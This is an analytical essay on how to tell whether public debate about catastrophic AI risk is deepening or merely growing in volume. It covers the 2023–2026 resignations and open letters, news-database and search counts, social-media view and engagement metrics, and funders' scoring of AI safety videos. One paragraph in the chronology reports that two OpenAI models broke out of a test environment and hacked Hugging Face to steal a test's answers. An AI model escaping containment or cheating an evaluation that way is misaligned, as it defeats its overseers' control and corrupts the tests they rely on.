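# Measuring whether public debate about catastrophic AI risk is deepening or only growing in volume

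## What it would mean for the debate to deepen

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. For years, mostly AI researchers and members of a few online forums discussed it. From 2023 onwards, open letters and resignations brought it to a general audience in bursts, the largest so far in September 2026. It is easy to show that more people now hear about the risk, but much harder to show that they reason about it more, or better. Three resignations from AI companies illustrate the difficulty.

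In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, written for the business magazine Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the view counts for three resignations from AI companies and concluded that the reach had changed and "not obviously the argument". Jan Leike, who led work at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), resigned in May 2024 and wrote on the social platform X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, quit in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views within days.

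The comparison is rough because Lichtenberg gives a 48-hour window for Sharma's count and none for Leike's. The messages were also less alike than the article implies. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike's complaint concerned the priorities of one company's leadership. According to NDTV, Sharma's letter described a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The closest precedent for that claim is probably an open letter from March 2023, and *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, by the communication professor Serazio (2026), draws the same parallel. So the argument may well not have advanced, but this is a commentator's impression based on a handful of texts.

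### Bursts of attention since 2023

The first burst began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It launched in late March (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, 2023) and had 31,810 signatures by August 2026. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced his departure from Google. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). At the end of that month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a 22-word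 statement, which TIME printed in full. It places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

The next large burst came in the autumn of 2025. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) would end in extinction. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signers including Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total had reached 134,015 by August 2026.

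In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Shortly afterwards, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) stresses its cautious wording. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down now.

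Coxon's post came next, with over 115 million views on 9 September (Axios' *Scoop*), 142 million about 36 hours after it appeared (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026) and later 150 million (The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put his own odds of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Politicians reacted within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause development, and even the Republican Ted Cruz, a loud advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Rozen, reporting for Reuters, judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings by laboratory staff, with Democrats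 leading and fewer Republicans joining them. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, dismissed it all as a "doom loop".

### Volume, and five parts of depth

Volume is how much people say or see about the risk, measured in articles, posts, searches and views. Everything in the chronology above shows a rise in volume, though it may show other changes too. Depth is the extent to which people give reasons, answer objections, contribute independently, hold lasting opinions and treat the risk as a real priority. These five can change separately, so a researcher learns more by measuring each one than by averaging them into a single score.

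A debate deepens in one sense when a larger share of articles give reasons for their claims. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) divides the prediction that AI will end humanity by 2030 into several claims: dangerous capabilities will exist by then, someone will deploy them, they will defeat the safeguards, and the outcome will be extinction and not some lesser disaster. Each claim needs its own argument, so a coder can count the articles that argue for at least one. If their share rose from 20 to 40 percent (invented figures), the debate would have deepened in this sense. If the number of articles grew tenfold and the share stayed at 20 percent, only volume would have grown. Most people who signed the July statement gave no public reasons with their signature. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of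 signatories on the day of publication and found 1,134, of whom 70 (about 6 percent) had left a public comment. The others may have had excellent reasons, but signing did not add those reasons to the debate.

*Objections answered.* An objection counts as answered when somebody on the other side takes up its content and rebuts it, concedes it or narrows the original claim. Many of the September warnings rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) raises a good test case, objecting that this account understates the human bottlenecks in building models and in allocating resources inside organisations. The debate would be deepening if people replied about those bottlenecks and the replies drew fresh objections, and only growing in volume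 if both camps restated their opening positions to larger audiences. Coxon did give a fair answer to one objection within a day, but it concerned his motives rather than the bottlenecks. In response to the suspicion that he was doing marketing, he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

*Independent contributors.* Ten people who each examined the evidence add more than ten who repeat what one of them said. This part rises when people with no ties to the AI companies or existing campaign groups publish analyses based on their own material. It stays flat when a thousand articles lead back to one post. There is some reason to doubt that September's contributors were independent. Hubinger and the first researchers to back Coxon were his colleagues, so their agreement is good evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe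 but weaker evidence that those beliefs are true. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects that he also asked advocacy groups to amplify the post, but calls this normal practice and not a mass political campaign. Goertzel (2026) goes much further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleging an operation orchestrated by an ideological network. Johnston (2026), who runs an AI watchdog group, argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are boosting the attacks on people who warn about AI. If Goertzel and Johnston are both partly right, much of the volume on each side comes from few independent sources.

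*Opinions that last.* An opinion has some substance if a person still holds it months later, after news coverage has faded and they have heard the case against it. Debate would appear to be deepening on this measure if a panel of respondents gave the same answer in September and the following spring, and flat if worry jumped in the week of a viral post and then fell back. Signature totals are not evidence of persistence, because a cumulative list can only grow. The superintelligence statement went from 15,000 names to 134,015, but that total still includes people who have since changed their minds or forgotten that they signed.

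*Priority against other issues.* People can sincerely call a risk grave yet give it no weight when they vote. Priority rises when they name the risk as important without prompting, or give something up to reduce it. It stays flat when large majorities express concern to a pollster who raises the subject, but hardly anyone brings it up unasked. For politicians, the equivalent evidence is committee time and votes. Cruz answered Coxon's warning by pointing to a bill he was preparing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Rozen records that Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had already been working on it "for quite a while", so the bill was under way before the burst and cannot count as its effect. Coxon's post also gave the public little to rank, since it leaves open what anyone should do, as Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher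 claims that AI could kill us all*.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users take it to measure. Reports of Coxon's view count show how quickly it can be lost. Axios reported 142 million views. A view is one display of a post on a screen, and one person can produce several. Huamani (2026) wrote in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report, that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", which treats displays as people. Goertzel, relaying the media's account, describes a hundred million people reading the post within a day. Lichtenberg then cites over 100 million accounts on X as a sign that the extinction claim has entered the range of acceptable political opinion, which makes the readers sound like supporters. The number scarcely changed, but what it was taken to measure went from displays to people,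 then to readers, then to something close to agreement. Each step would need evidence that a view count does not provide, such as how many distinct people saw the post, how long they spent on it and what they thought of it.

A measure of depth should rise when people reason more and stay the same when only something else changes. View counts fail the second condition. Lichtenberg mentions the timing of X's algorithm and the accounts that happen to amplify a post first, while Lambert suggests that a year of AI incidents had left the public ready to react. Either could account for much of the sixteenfold gap between Coxon and Leike without any change in what people argue. Measures of depth can fail in the same way. A coder who treats long articles as well-reasoned ones will record a deepening debate whenever newspapers switch from short news items to profiles of the people involved.

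### Depth is separate from truth

None of the five parts depends on whether the risk is real. Lambert puts the probability of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing" and gives reasons for doubting runaway self-improvement, but thinks biological risks and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure deserve debate. If the public worked through those arguments and came to agree with them, it would have deepened its debate and rejected the extinction claim. Repetition can make a claim seem plausible whether it is true or false, so belief in a true warning can also spread without the debate deepening. If Coxon is right, a few sentences in a social media feed carried a true warning to an enormous audience, most of whom saw no argument for it.

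Someone who has examined the extinction claim and rejected it will sensibly rank the risk as a low priority. A low ranking is evidence of shallowness only among people who also say they are seriously worried, so a researcher has to compare each person's stated worry with their ranking instead of comparing national averages.

### Two readings of September 2026

On one reading, September was an overdue public reckoning. Insiders had warned for years, and Common Dreams reported that critics faulted Congress for failing to regulate despite their warnings. The former Canadian parliamentarian Angus (2026), in *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING*, wrote that politicians of both US parties were talking about action for the first time in memory. People also had new evidence. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, grants that the message was old, but quotes the suggestion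 that the Hugging Face breach had supplied a tangible example of AI going rogue. If the breach is what moved people, they shouldn't be faulted for not listening sooner, because they waited for an incident and then updated their views.

The other reading is that September was a panic, a sales pitch, or both. The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction scenario a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Critics summarised in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) suspect the companies of talking up their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour incumbents. Serazio argues more carefully that a technology that could end civilisation is by implication worth an enormous investment, so a warning works as advertising even if the person giving it is sincere and the risk is real. Coxon's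 forfeited equity is good evidence against the cruder charge of personal profit, but it doesn't rebut Serazio's argument.

| Part of depth | Expected after an overdue reckoning | Expected after a panic or sales pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | A growing share of texts argue for a mechanism and use incidents as evidence | Texts repeat the deadline and the 10 percent figure; the share with a mechanism is flat |
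| Objections answered | Replies address bottlenecks and safeguards, and some claims narrow | The exchange turns on motives and funding |
| Independent contributors | People outside the companies and campaign groups publish their own analyses | Most texts trace back to a few posts and their promoters |
| Opinions that last | Views formed in September survive the end of the coverage and exposure to counterarguments | Worry returns to its earlier level as coverage fades |
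| Priority | More people raise the risk unprompted, and legislators give it time and votes | People express worry when asked and rank other issues first |

A surge of views, alarmed senators and a jump in the number of people who say they are worried fit both readings, so we cannot use the facts that filled the news that month to choose between them. The second reading also covers both a panic and a sales pitch, which should give different results in the fourth row. A panic should fade within months, while a sales pitch can last as long as companies have shares and subscriptions to sell. The third row, the number of contributors with nothing to gain from the impression that AI is immensely powerful, is a better test for a sales pitch.

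## Counting coverage, searches, views and time spent

Most of the evidence that the debate about catastrophic AI risk has grown consists of counts of articles, searches, page views and displays of posts. These counts are easy to collect, and they cover years when hardly any pollster asked about AI and extinction. They measure volume, although some, such as minutes watched, come a little closer to measuring depth. All of them depend on decisions about what to include, which can change a total severalfold.

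### Articles in news databases

To count articles, a researcher queries a news archive, discards irrelevant results and counts the rest. Precision is the share of retrieved articles that are about the subject. Recall is the share of all articles about the subject that the query retrieved. A broad query usually raises recall but lowers precision, and a narrow one does the opposite.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the newspaper archive Nexis for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, but only about 200 from UK newspapers, so the count is hard to interpret without a list of the newspapers included. The search probably missed many relevant articles. The 22-word statement of May 2023 uses the phrase "the risk of extinction" but not the word "existential",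 so the query would miss a short news item that only quoted the statement, as well as an article built around Coxon's phrase "kill us all". The search also returned some articles that were mainly about other subjects. One that Nerlich quotes, from the Guardian in 2017, was about a call to ban autonomous weapons and mentioned Elon Musk's worries about AI as background.

The number of articles a search returns can depend on whether the database processes AND or OR first. Nerlich gives the query as "existential risk" AND AI OR "artificial intelligence". A database that processes the AND first would return every article containing "artificial intelligence", whether or not it mentioned any risk. Nexis probably processed the OR first, as intended, because the total was only 2,000 articles over 18 years, but another archive might not.

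A raw count of search results can consist mostly of duplicates and false matches. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, used Google to search 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites for the year centred on ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Of the 15,539 articles they retrieved, 132 were not in English, 4,827 were complete or near-complete duplicates, and 4,525 mentioned AI only outside the body of the article, in places such as the web page's code. Removing these left 6,055 articles, or 39 percent.

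Coverage of AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, according to Ryazanov and colleagues. They collected the data around June 2023 and note signs that Google favours recent results, so their search may have found a larger share of the later articles than of the earlier ones. They could not determine whether this preference affected their sample. I expect that correcting for it would lower the tenfold figure somewhat but still leave a rise.

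Whether to keep duplicate articles depends on what a researcher is measuring. If 200 websites carry the same Associated Press report, readers have 200 chances to come across it, but only one newsroom wrote it. The researcher should therefore keep the copies when measuring reach and delete them when counting independent contributors.

Earlier researchers avoided some of these difficulties by studying a single newspaper, so that changes in the mix of sources could not make coverage appear to grow. In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times. Ryazanov and colleagues place that study among the majority that found reporting on AI to be positive overall, although loss of control was already one of the darker themes in that literature. The drawback, they point out, is that the New York Times is the main source in six of the most comprehensive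 studies of AI coverage, while most people get their news from free websites.

### Growth in coverage and growth in share

Articles on catastrophic risk can multiply simply because articles on AI do. The number of risk articles equals the number of AI articles times the risk's share of them, so growth splits into two factors:

growth in risk articles = growth in all AI articles × growth in the risk's share

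Suppose, with invented figures, that newspapers publish 1,000 articles on AI in one month, of which 50 (5 percent) discuss catastrophic risk. A year later they publish 5,000 in a month, of which 150 (3 percent) discuss it. Articles on the risk have tripled, but their share of AI coverage has fallen because that coverage grew fivefold. A campaigner could truthfully report the increase, and a sceptic could truthfully report the smaller share. If AI coverage grew tenfold in the months after ChatGPT's release, as estimated, articles on extinction would have had to grow more than tenfold for their share to rise.

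The number of articles about extinction measures how much coverage of the risk readers are exposed to, whatever else the papers print. Their share of all AI articles is a better guide to whether the risk is gaining on other AI subjects. But that share can fall without anybody losing interest, because as companies put AI into ordinary products, more articles about phones, banks and films mention it in passing. It helps to report the risk's share of articles about AI's harms as well, since product news affects that share much less.

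### The place of existential risk in news about AI

Two studies by the same team provide the best available shares for the years before the recent bursts. For the first, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT, which monitors online news worldwide, for 41 keywords in coverage from January 2022 to October 2024 and obtained 1,218,058 web addresses. Keeping only national news outlets with a usable political bias rating left 163,314, and paywalls and dead links reduced these to 42,853 articles from 27 countries. A few of the keywords, such as "virtual reality" and "weapons system", can match articles unrelated to AI.

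OpenAI's model GPT-4o identified articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, summarised each negative effect in one sentence, and sorted the sentences into categories. This produced 47,731 sentences from 16,312 articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of those articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent, cognitive risks such as over-reliance in 14.2 percent, and harmful content in 8.3 percent. Existential risk, meaning the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, ranked fifth of six at 7.2 percent, ahead of environmental risk at 1.9 percent.

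That ranking leaves out six of Allaham and colleagues' twelve categories, which they dropped because GPT-4o missed too many cases. In the full list, ordered by number of sentences, existential risk is ninth. The percentage depends just as much on the denominator. Existential risk appears in 7.2 percent of the articles that report some harm and accounts for 3.5 percent of all the harms in them, but it appears in about 2.8 percent of the 42,853 articles on AI.

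GPT-4o also overcounted existential risk by about a quarter in a sample of 1,060 sentences that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. They put 38 sentences in that category. The model put 48 there, including 36 of the 38, which gives a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.75. If the same error rates held for whole articles, the true figure would be nearer 6 percent than 7, though 38 cases are few to base a correction on. The printed instructions to the model define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness and transparency, which is almost word for word the definition of the ethics category. Either this is a misprint or GPT-4o relied on the label instead of the definition. The high recall suggests that the wrong definition did little harm, but anyone who reuses the instructions should correct it.

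Outlets on the right wrote about existential risk somewhat more often than those on the left, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent. Allaham and colleagues took the political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and report no significance test for this difference. Some regional figures come from very small samples. Right-wing outlets in Oceania had the highest value in the study, 23.1 percent, but the sample includes very little from them.

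The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Like the first, it uses GDELT and GPT-4o and covers the same months, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. The corpus shrank from 921,057 web addresses to 31,252 articles with retrievable text, of which 12,385 described some harm. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risks.

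None of the seven domains is existential risk. The nearest, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 14.4 percent of articles in Australia, 20.1 percent in the US and 21.4 percent in Israel. Those figures don't measure coverage of extinction, because the domain includes not only AI that pursues its own goals against human interests but also chatbots that make errors, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. An article about someone using AI to build a weapon of mass destruction belongs in a different domain, for malicious use. GPT-4o's score for the safety domain was perfect on hand-labelled examples, but even accurate sorting into these domains doesn't measure coverage of catastrophic risk.

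In the US sample, right-wing outlets gave a larger share of their articles than left-wing outlets to malicious use (43.1 percent compared with 36.2) and to discrimination and toxic content (36.1 compared with 24.9), often as complaints about "woke" AI. They gave a smaller share to socioeconomic and environmental harm (25.7 compared with 36.7). Within the safety domain, left-wing outlets wrote about ChatGPT's weak guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote about human extinction or loss of control over civilisation. Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with quotations, not a count. The labels "left" and "right" also cover only a handful of publications. Five websites, led by Hot Air and NewsBusters, supplied 430 of the roughly 460 right-wing articles, while the largest source on the left was Mashable, which writes mainly about technology and entertainment. Some of the apparent political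 difference may therefore reflect the type of site. Both corpora also end in October 2024, and in September 2026 Democratic politicians reacted most strongly to Coxon.

### Searches and encyclopedia pages

Google Trends is often cited as a count of searches, but it is an index. Google takes a sample of searches, divides those for the chosen term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100:

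index = 100 × (share of searches in this period) ÷ (highest share in any period on the chart)

Suppose a phrase normally makes up 2 of every million searches and reaches 8 in May 2023 (invented figures). The chart sets the peak to 100, which puts the ordinary week at 25. If a later burst reaches 80 per million, a new chart that includes it will show the May peak as 10 and the ordinary week as 2 or 3, although the phrase's share of searches in those weeks has not changed. An old chart and a new one therefore cannot be compared by eye. Two terms can be compared only on the same chart, because on separate charts each is scaled to its own peak. The data are a sample, so repeating a query can return slightly different values. A 0 means there were too few searches to register, not that there were none.

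Google's search index runs in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the largest ratio anyone can read from a chart of it is 100 to 1, or two orders of magnitude. Ryazanov and colleagues chart the index for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and say that interest rose to levels "several orders of magnitude higher" than in the preceding year. Interest certainly surged, but the index cannot show a thousandfold rise. It also doesn't show why people searched. Someone who types "AI extinction" may be frightened, writing an essay or looking for a film.

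Wikipedia page views, by contrast, are true counts. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily totals for every article and separates out traffic it recognises as automated. One person who opens an article three times adds three views. Interest in catastrophic risk is also spread over several articles, such as those on existential risk from AI, alignment and people like Hinton, so a researcher who follows only one may mistake a shift between articles for a change in interest. Flat page views are weak evidence of flat interest, because people who instead read a summary on Google's results page or ask a chatbot do not load the article.

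### Views, bots and machine-written text

Platforms define a view differently. X counts each time a post is displayed, while YouTube counts plays. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted every start or replay of a Short, its vertical clip format, with no minimum watch time. A channel that publishes Shorts could show a jump in views that spring with no change in its audience.

Counting views of a thread on X also requires choosing which post to count. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), an article by a US news site, reproduced several of the September posts with their view counts as of 10 September. Coxon's post saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone had 24.1 million views. The totals above 100 million that other outlets reported that week therefore probably refer to the first post in his thread, in which he announced his resignation, or to several posts added together.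 In either case, most of the reported views seem not to have been of the extinction claim. Hubinger also quoted the claim in a post with 40.2 million views, but adding the two counts would not give the number of people who saw it, because many users must have seen both posts.

Automated accounts can view, like, repost and write, so they can inflate nearly every count discussed here. Counting only news articles from a list of approved outlets gives some protection. Allaham and colleagues used such a list to exclude corporate and technical blogs, which removed about four-fifths of the web addresses they had collected. A list like this would also exclude most sites that publish machine-written text in bulk, but not a machine-written article in an approved newspaper.

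Replies and comments are harder, because no such list exists for them, and software that detects machine-written text makes mistakes in both directions. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 replies are machine-written, and a detector catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the human ones. It flags 1,400 replies, of which 950 are machine-written and 450 are human, so deleting every flagged reply would remove almost a third of them wrongly. The researcher can still estimate the number of machine-written replies without knowing which they are, by subtracting the expected false alarms and correcting for the misses: (1,400 − 0.05 × 10,000) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 1,000. This works only while the detector's error rates hold, and they tend to worsen as new models appear. Some people also have an argument of their own and ask a chatbot to phrase it. A detector may rightly flag their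 text, but a researcher counting contributors to a debate should probably include them.

### From views to engagement

Engagement is what people do with an item beyond being shown it. Dividing replies, reposts and likes by views gives rates that can be compared between posts with very different view counts. Coxon's extinction post had 1,320 replies, 13,800 reposts and 119,000 likes, or about 55 replies, 570 reposts and 4,900 likes per million views. The table compares these rates with those of four posts by other AI researchers that Zeteo reproduced. Among these researchers, Anna Wang and Drake Thomas work at Anthropic, and Jason Wolfe works at OpenAI.

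| Post | Views | Replies per million views | Reposts per million views | Likes per million views | Replies per 100 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | 24.1 million | 55 | 570 | 4,900 | 1.1 |
| Hubinger | 40.2 million | 120 | 230 | 1,400 | 8.2 |
| Wang | 2.01 million | 420 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 3.8 |
| Thomas | 1.01 million | 290 | 430 | 4,800 | 6.1 |
| Wolfe | 506,000 | 160 | 410 | 2,900 | 5.5 |

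The ratios do set an upper limit on active participation. At most 119,000 accounts liked the extinction post and at most 1,320 replied to it directly, so saying that 24 million people "engaged" with the claim is a large overstatement. Wang's post had a twelfth of Coxon's views but more than twice his rate of likes, probably because X showed it mostly to people who were already following the subject, while the larger posts also reached users who scrolled past.

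These figures are weak evidence of what anybody thought. A like can mean agreement, sympathy or a wish to find the post again. Hubinger drew over seven times as many replies per like as Coxon did, which could reflect hostility, curiosity about his figure of more than 10 percent, or people asking why he still worked at Anthropic. Finding out would require reading the replies. People who answer a thread often reply to its first post, so this post would have fewer replies than the thread received. Because the one-in-200 rate counts displays rather than people, the share of people who liked the post is higher by an unknown amount.

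Time spent is harder to produce by accident than a view. One measure of it is completion, the share of viewers who reach the end. Michael Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, published figures for his most viewed TikTok clip. It had 1.4 million views, 15.5 percent of viewers (about 217,000) watched the whole clip, and 11,000 people then followed his account, equal to 5 percent of those who finished and 0.8 percent of those who started. Trazzi also reports that 10 percent of the audience was still there at the end, so two figures that could both be called completion differ substantially for the same clip. Completion also favours short clips, because 20 seconds is easier to finish than an hour. His most viewed podcasts average 12 percent of their length watched, against about 40 percent for a 12-minute video, but 12 percent of a two-hour conversation is more than 14 minutes.

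Return visits would be a better measure of interest than either figure. Someone who comes back to the subject a month later, without a new scandal to prompt them, has shown some interest of their own. Measuring this requires following individual accounts, for example to find what share of the people who watched a first video in September watched another in November. Platforms have this data, but outsiders mostly see totals for each video and cannot tell whether ten videos had ten different audiences or the same one.

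### Minutes watched, adjusted for quality

The most ambitious attempt to turn such figures into a single score comes from people who fund AI safety work. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, compared YouTube channels in the manner of GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by what they achieve per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

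quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms estimate the minutes watched. Where a channel's owner supplied no data, the share watched was set at 33 percent. Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world and higher for viewers with more influence, money or relevant talent. Qf is the fidelity of the message, measured against the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. A video scores 1 if a minute of it does as much good as a minute of his average video, and 0.5 if it takes two minutes to do so. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear.

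For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes and a cost of $1 million over ten years, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12. With the other two weights at 1, the score is about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that YouTube advertising buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

Miles then replied in the comments. His channel's true watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and the videos he made for another channel, Computerphile, added an estimated 97.3 million. He put his total funding at about $300,000. By his reckoning, the estimate was too low by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, which would bring the score to roughly 5,000. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, so the correction to the cost is open to dispute. The correction to the minutes is firm and alone multiplies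 the score by about four, without any change to the subjective weights.

The weights are even less reliable. Miles's 12 came largely from an informal survey in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at two social spots popular with San Francisco's AI crowd, to name AI safety YouTubers. Miles was the first name to come up every time, and three people said they worked in the field because of him. Trazzi objected that people name Miles because he was there first. The survey shows that insiders know Miles, not that his viewers are insiders. One reader of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the newsletter version of the same post, added that a channel at the top of the range is a poor reference point and suggested Anthropic's videos instead.

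Other commenters disputed the minutes. Trazzi thought that 33 percent was about three times too high for podcasts, and that some podcasts had bought views through advertising. He suggested checking the ratio of likes to views, and said that 50 likes on 20,000 views, or 0.25 percent, is 20 to 40 times too low for an unpromoted YouTube video. Abramovitch replied that advertising is already included in the costs and so needs no separate penalty. Trazzi's test does not apply to Coxon's 0.5 percent, which would otherwise look suspicious, because a view on X requires no click.

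A deeper objection is that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters less than the first. When one commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account moved from near the bottom to first, with 217 views per dollar, six times as many as the runner-up. Abramovitch said that counting every minute equally was close enough. But he also said he might prefer 100 million people watching two minutes to 4 million watching an hour, and would clearly prefer the hour only if 5 or 6 million people watched it. Two minutes for 100 million people is 200 million minutes, while an hour for 5 or 6 million is 300 to 360 million. His judgement therefore implies that a minute of the long video is worth around 60 percent of a minute of the short one.

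Finally, the funders ultimately want viewing time to lead to other results. One commenter compared minutes watched to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, rather than the malaria cases it prevents. The channel Siliconversations made a video entirely to persuade viewers to write to their representatives, and it led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or 2.5 percent. Trazzi reports that a collaboration with the much larger channel Rational Animations produced far fewer emails.

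All these are reasonable things for a funder with a goal to argue about, but Qm is a more basic flaw when the score is used to measure public debate. An evaluator who wants viewers to worry would give a negative score to a careful video arguing that extinction is very unlikely, and the more it was watched, the more negative the score would be. Someone studying the debate rather than campaigning in it should drop Qm and judge fidelity by how well a video explains its argument, whichever side it takes. The score would then be a useful weighted measure of attention, but it still wouldn't show whether viewers were persuaded by reasons.

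### Ranking systems and targets

Views and engagement are not independent measurements, because platforms use early engagement to decide what to show next. Platforms show a post that provokes quick reactions to more people, who add more reactions, so small early differences can become enormous differences in the final count. The first viewers are mostly followers, who like and reply at higher rates than the strangers who see the post later. A falling engagement rate is therefore expected for any post that spreads, and does not show that its argument became less compelling.

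Ranking also affects what a viewer watches next. A commenter on the work of Abramovitch and Chen argued that much of the value of a one-minute clip lies in steering the viewer's feed towards more videos about AI safety. That may help campaigners, but it makes repeat viewing a less reliable sign of interest. Someone who watches five videos on extinction in a week may have looked for them, or may have paused on the first while the platform supplied the other four. Searches and subscriptions are better evidence of interest because both take a deliberate act. Platforms also change their ranking rules without much notice, so a researcher who sees a sudden change in views should check whether views of videos on unrelated subjects changed on the same platform at the same time.

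Counts become even less reliable once people are rewarded for them, as Goodhart's law predicts. If funders pay for minutes, creators have a reason to make longer videos, and if they pay for views, to make more and shorter ones. Abramovitch said he was slightly worried about this, and he reported that creators in general already wanted him to do the analysis in whatever way gave them better numbers. Several asked for credit for future growth, and Trazzi recalculated his TikTok score from 18 to 389, partly by correcting a real error in the minutes and partly by leaving out weeks of unpaid work. Advertising also rewards longer videos. Another creator, Drew Spartz, earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. So if average watch time for videos about AI risk rises over the next few years, the cause may be creators responding to these incentives or viewers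 becoming more patient.

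## Telling a spike from a lasting rise

To find out whether the spikes in attention since 2023 had any lasting effect, a researcher has to compare the baseline, the ordinary level of attention between spikes, before and after each one. The height of a spike is not enough to go on, because coverage of a subject can rise twentyfold in a week and be back at its old level a month later, or rise modestly and never come back down.

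### Why attention falls

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". First, a problem alarms some experts, but the public hardly notices it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about the threat, and a newer issue usually takes its place. Finally, the problem enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest". Downs argued that even after interest declines, agencies founded at its height tend to survive, and the problem almost always keeps a higher average level of attention than it had before the public discovered it.

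According to Downs, a problem is likely to go through this cycle if most people don't suffer from it directly, if a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and if it doesn't stay exciting. Catastrophic AI risk fully meets the first condition, because the catastrophe has not happened to anyone. It also meets the second, since companies and users both gain from better AI. Whether it meets the third depends on how often incidents occur. The theory fits AI poorly in one respect, because Downs thought that conditions are usually worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards, whereas people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as the systems improve. If they are right, new incidents may restart the cycle before it ends.

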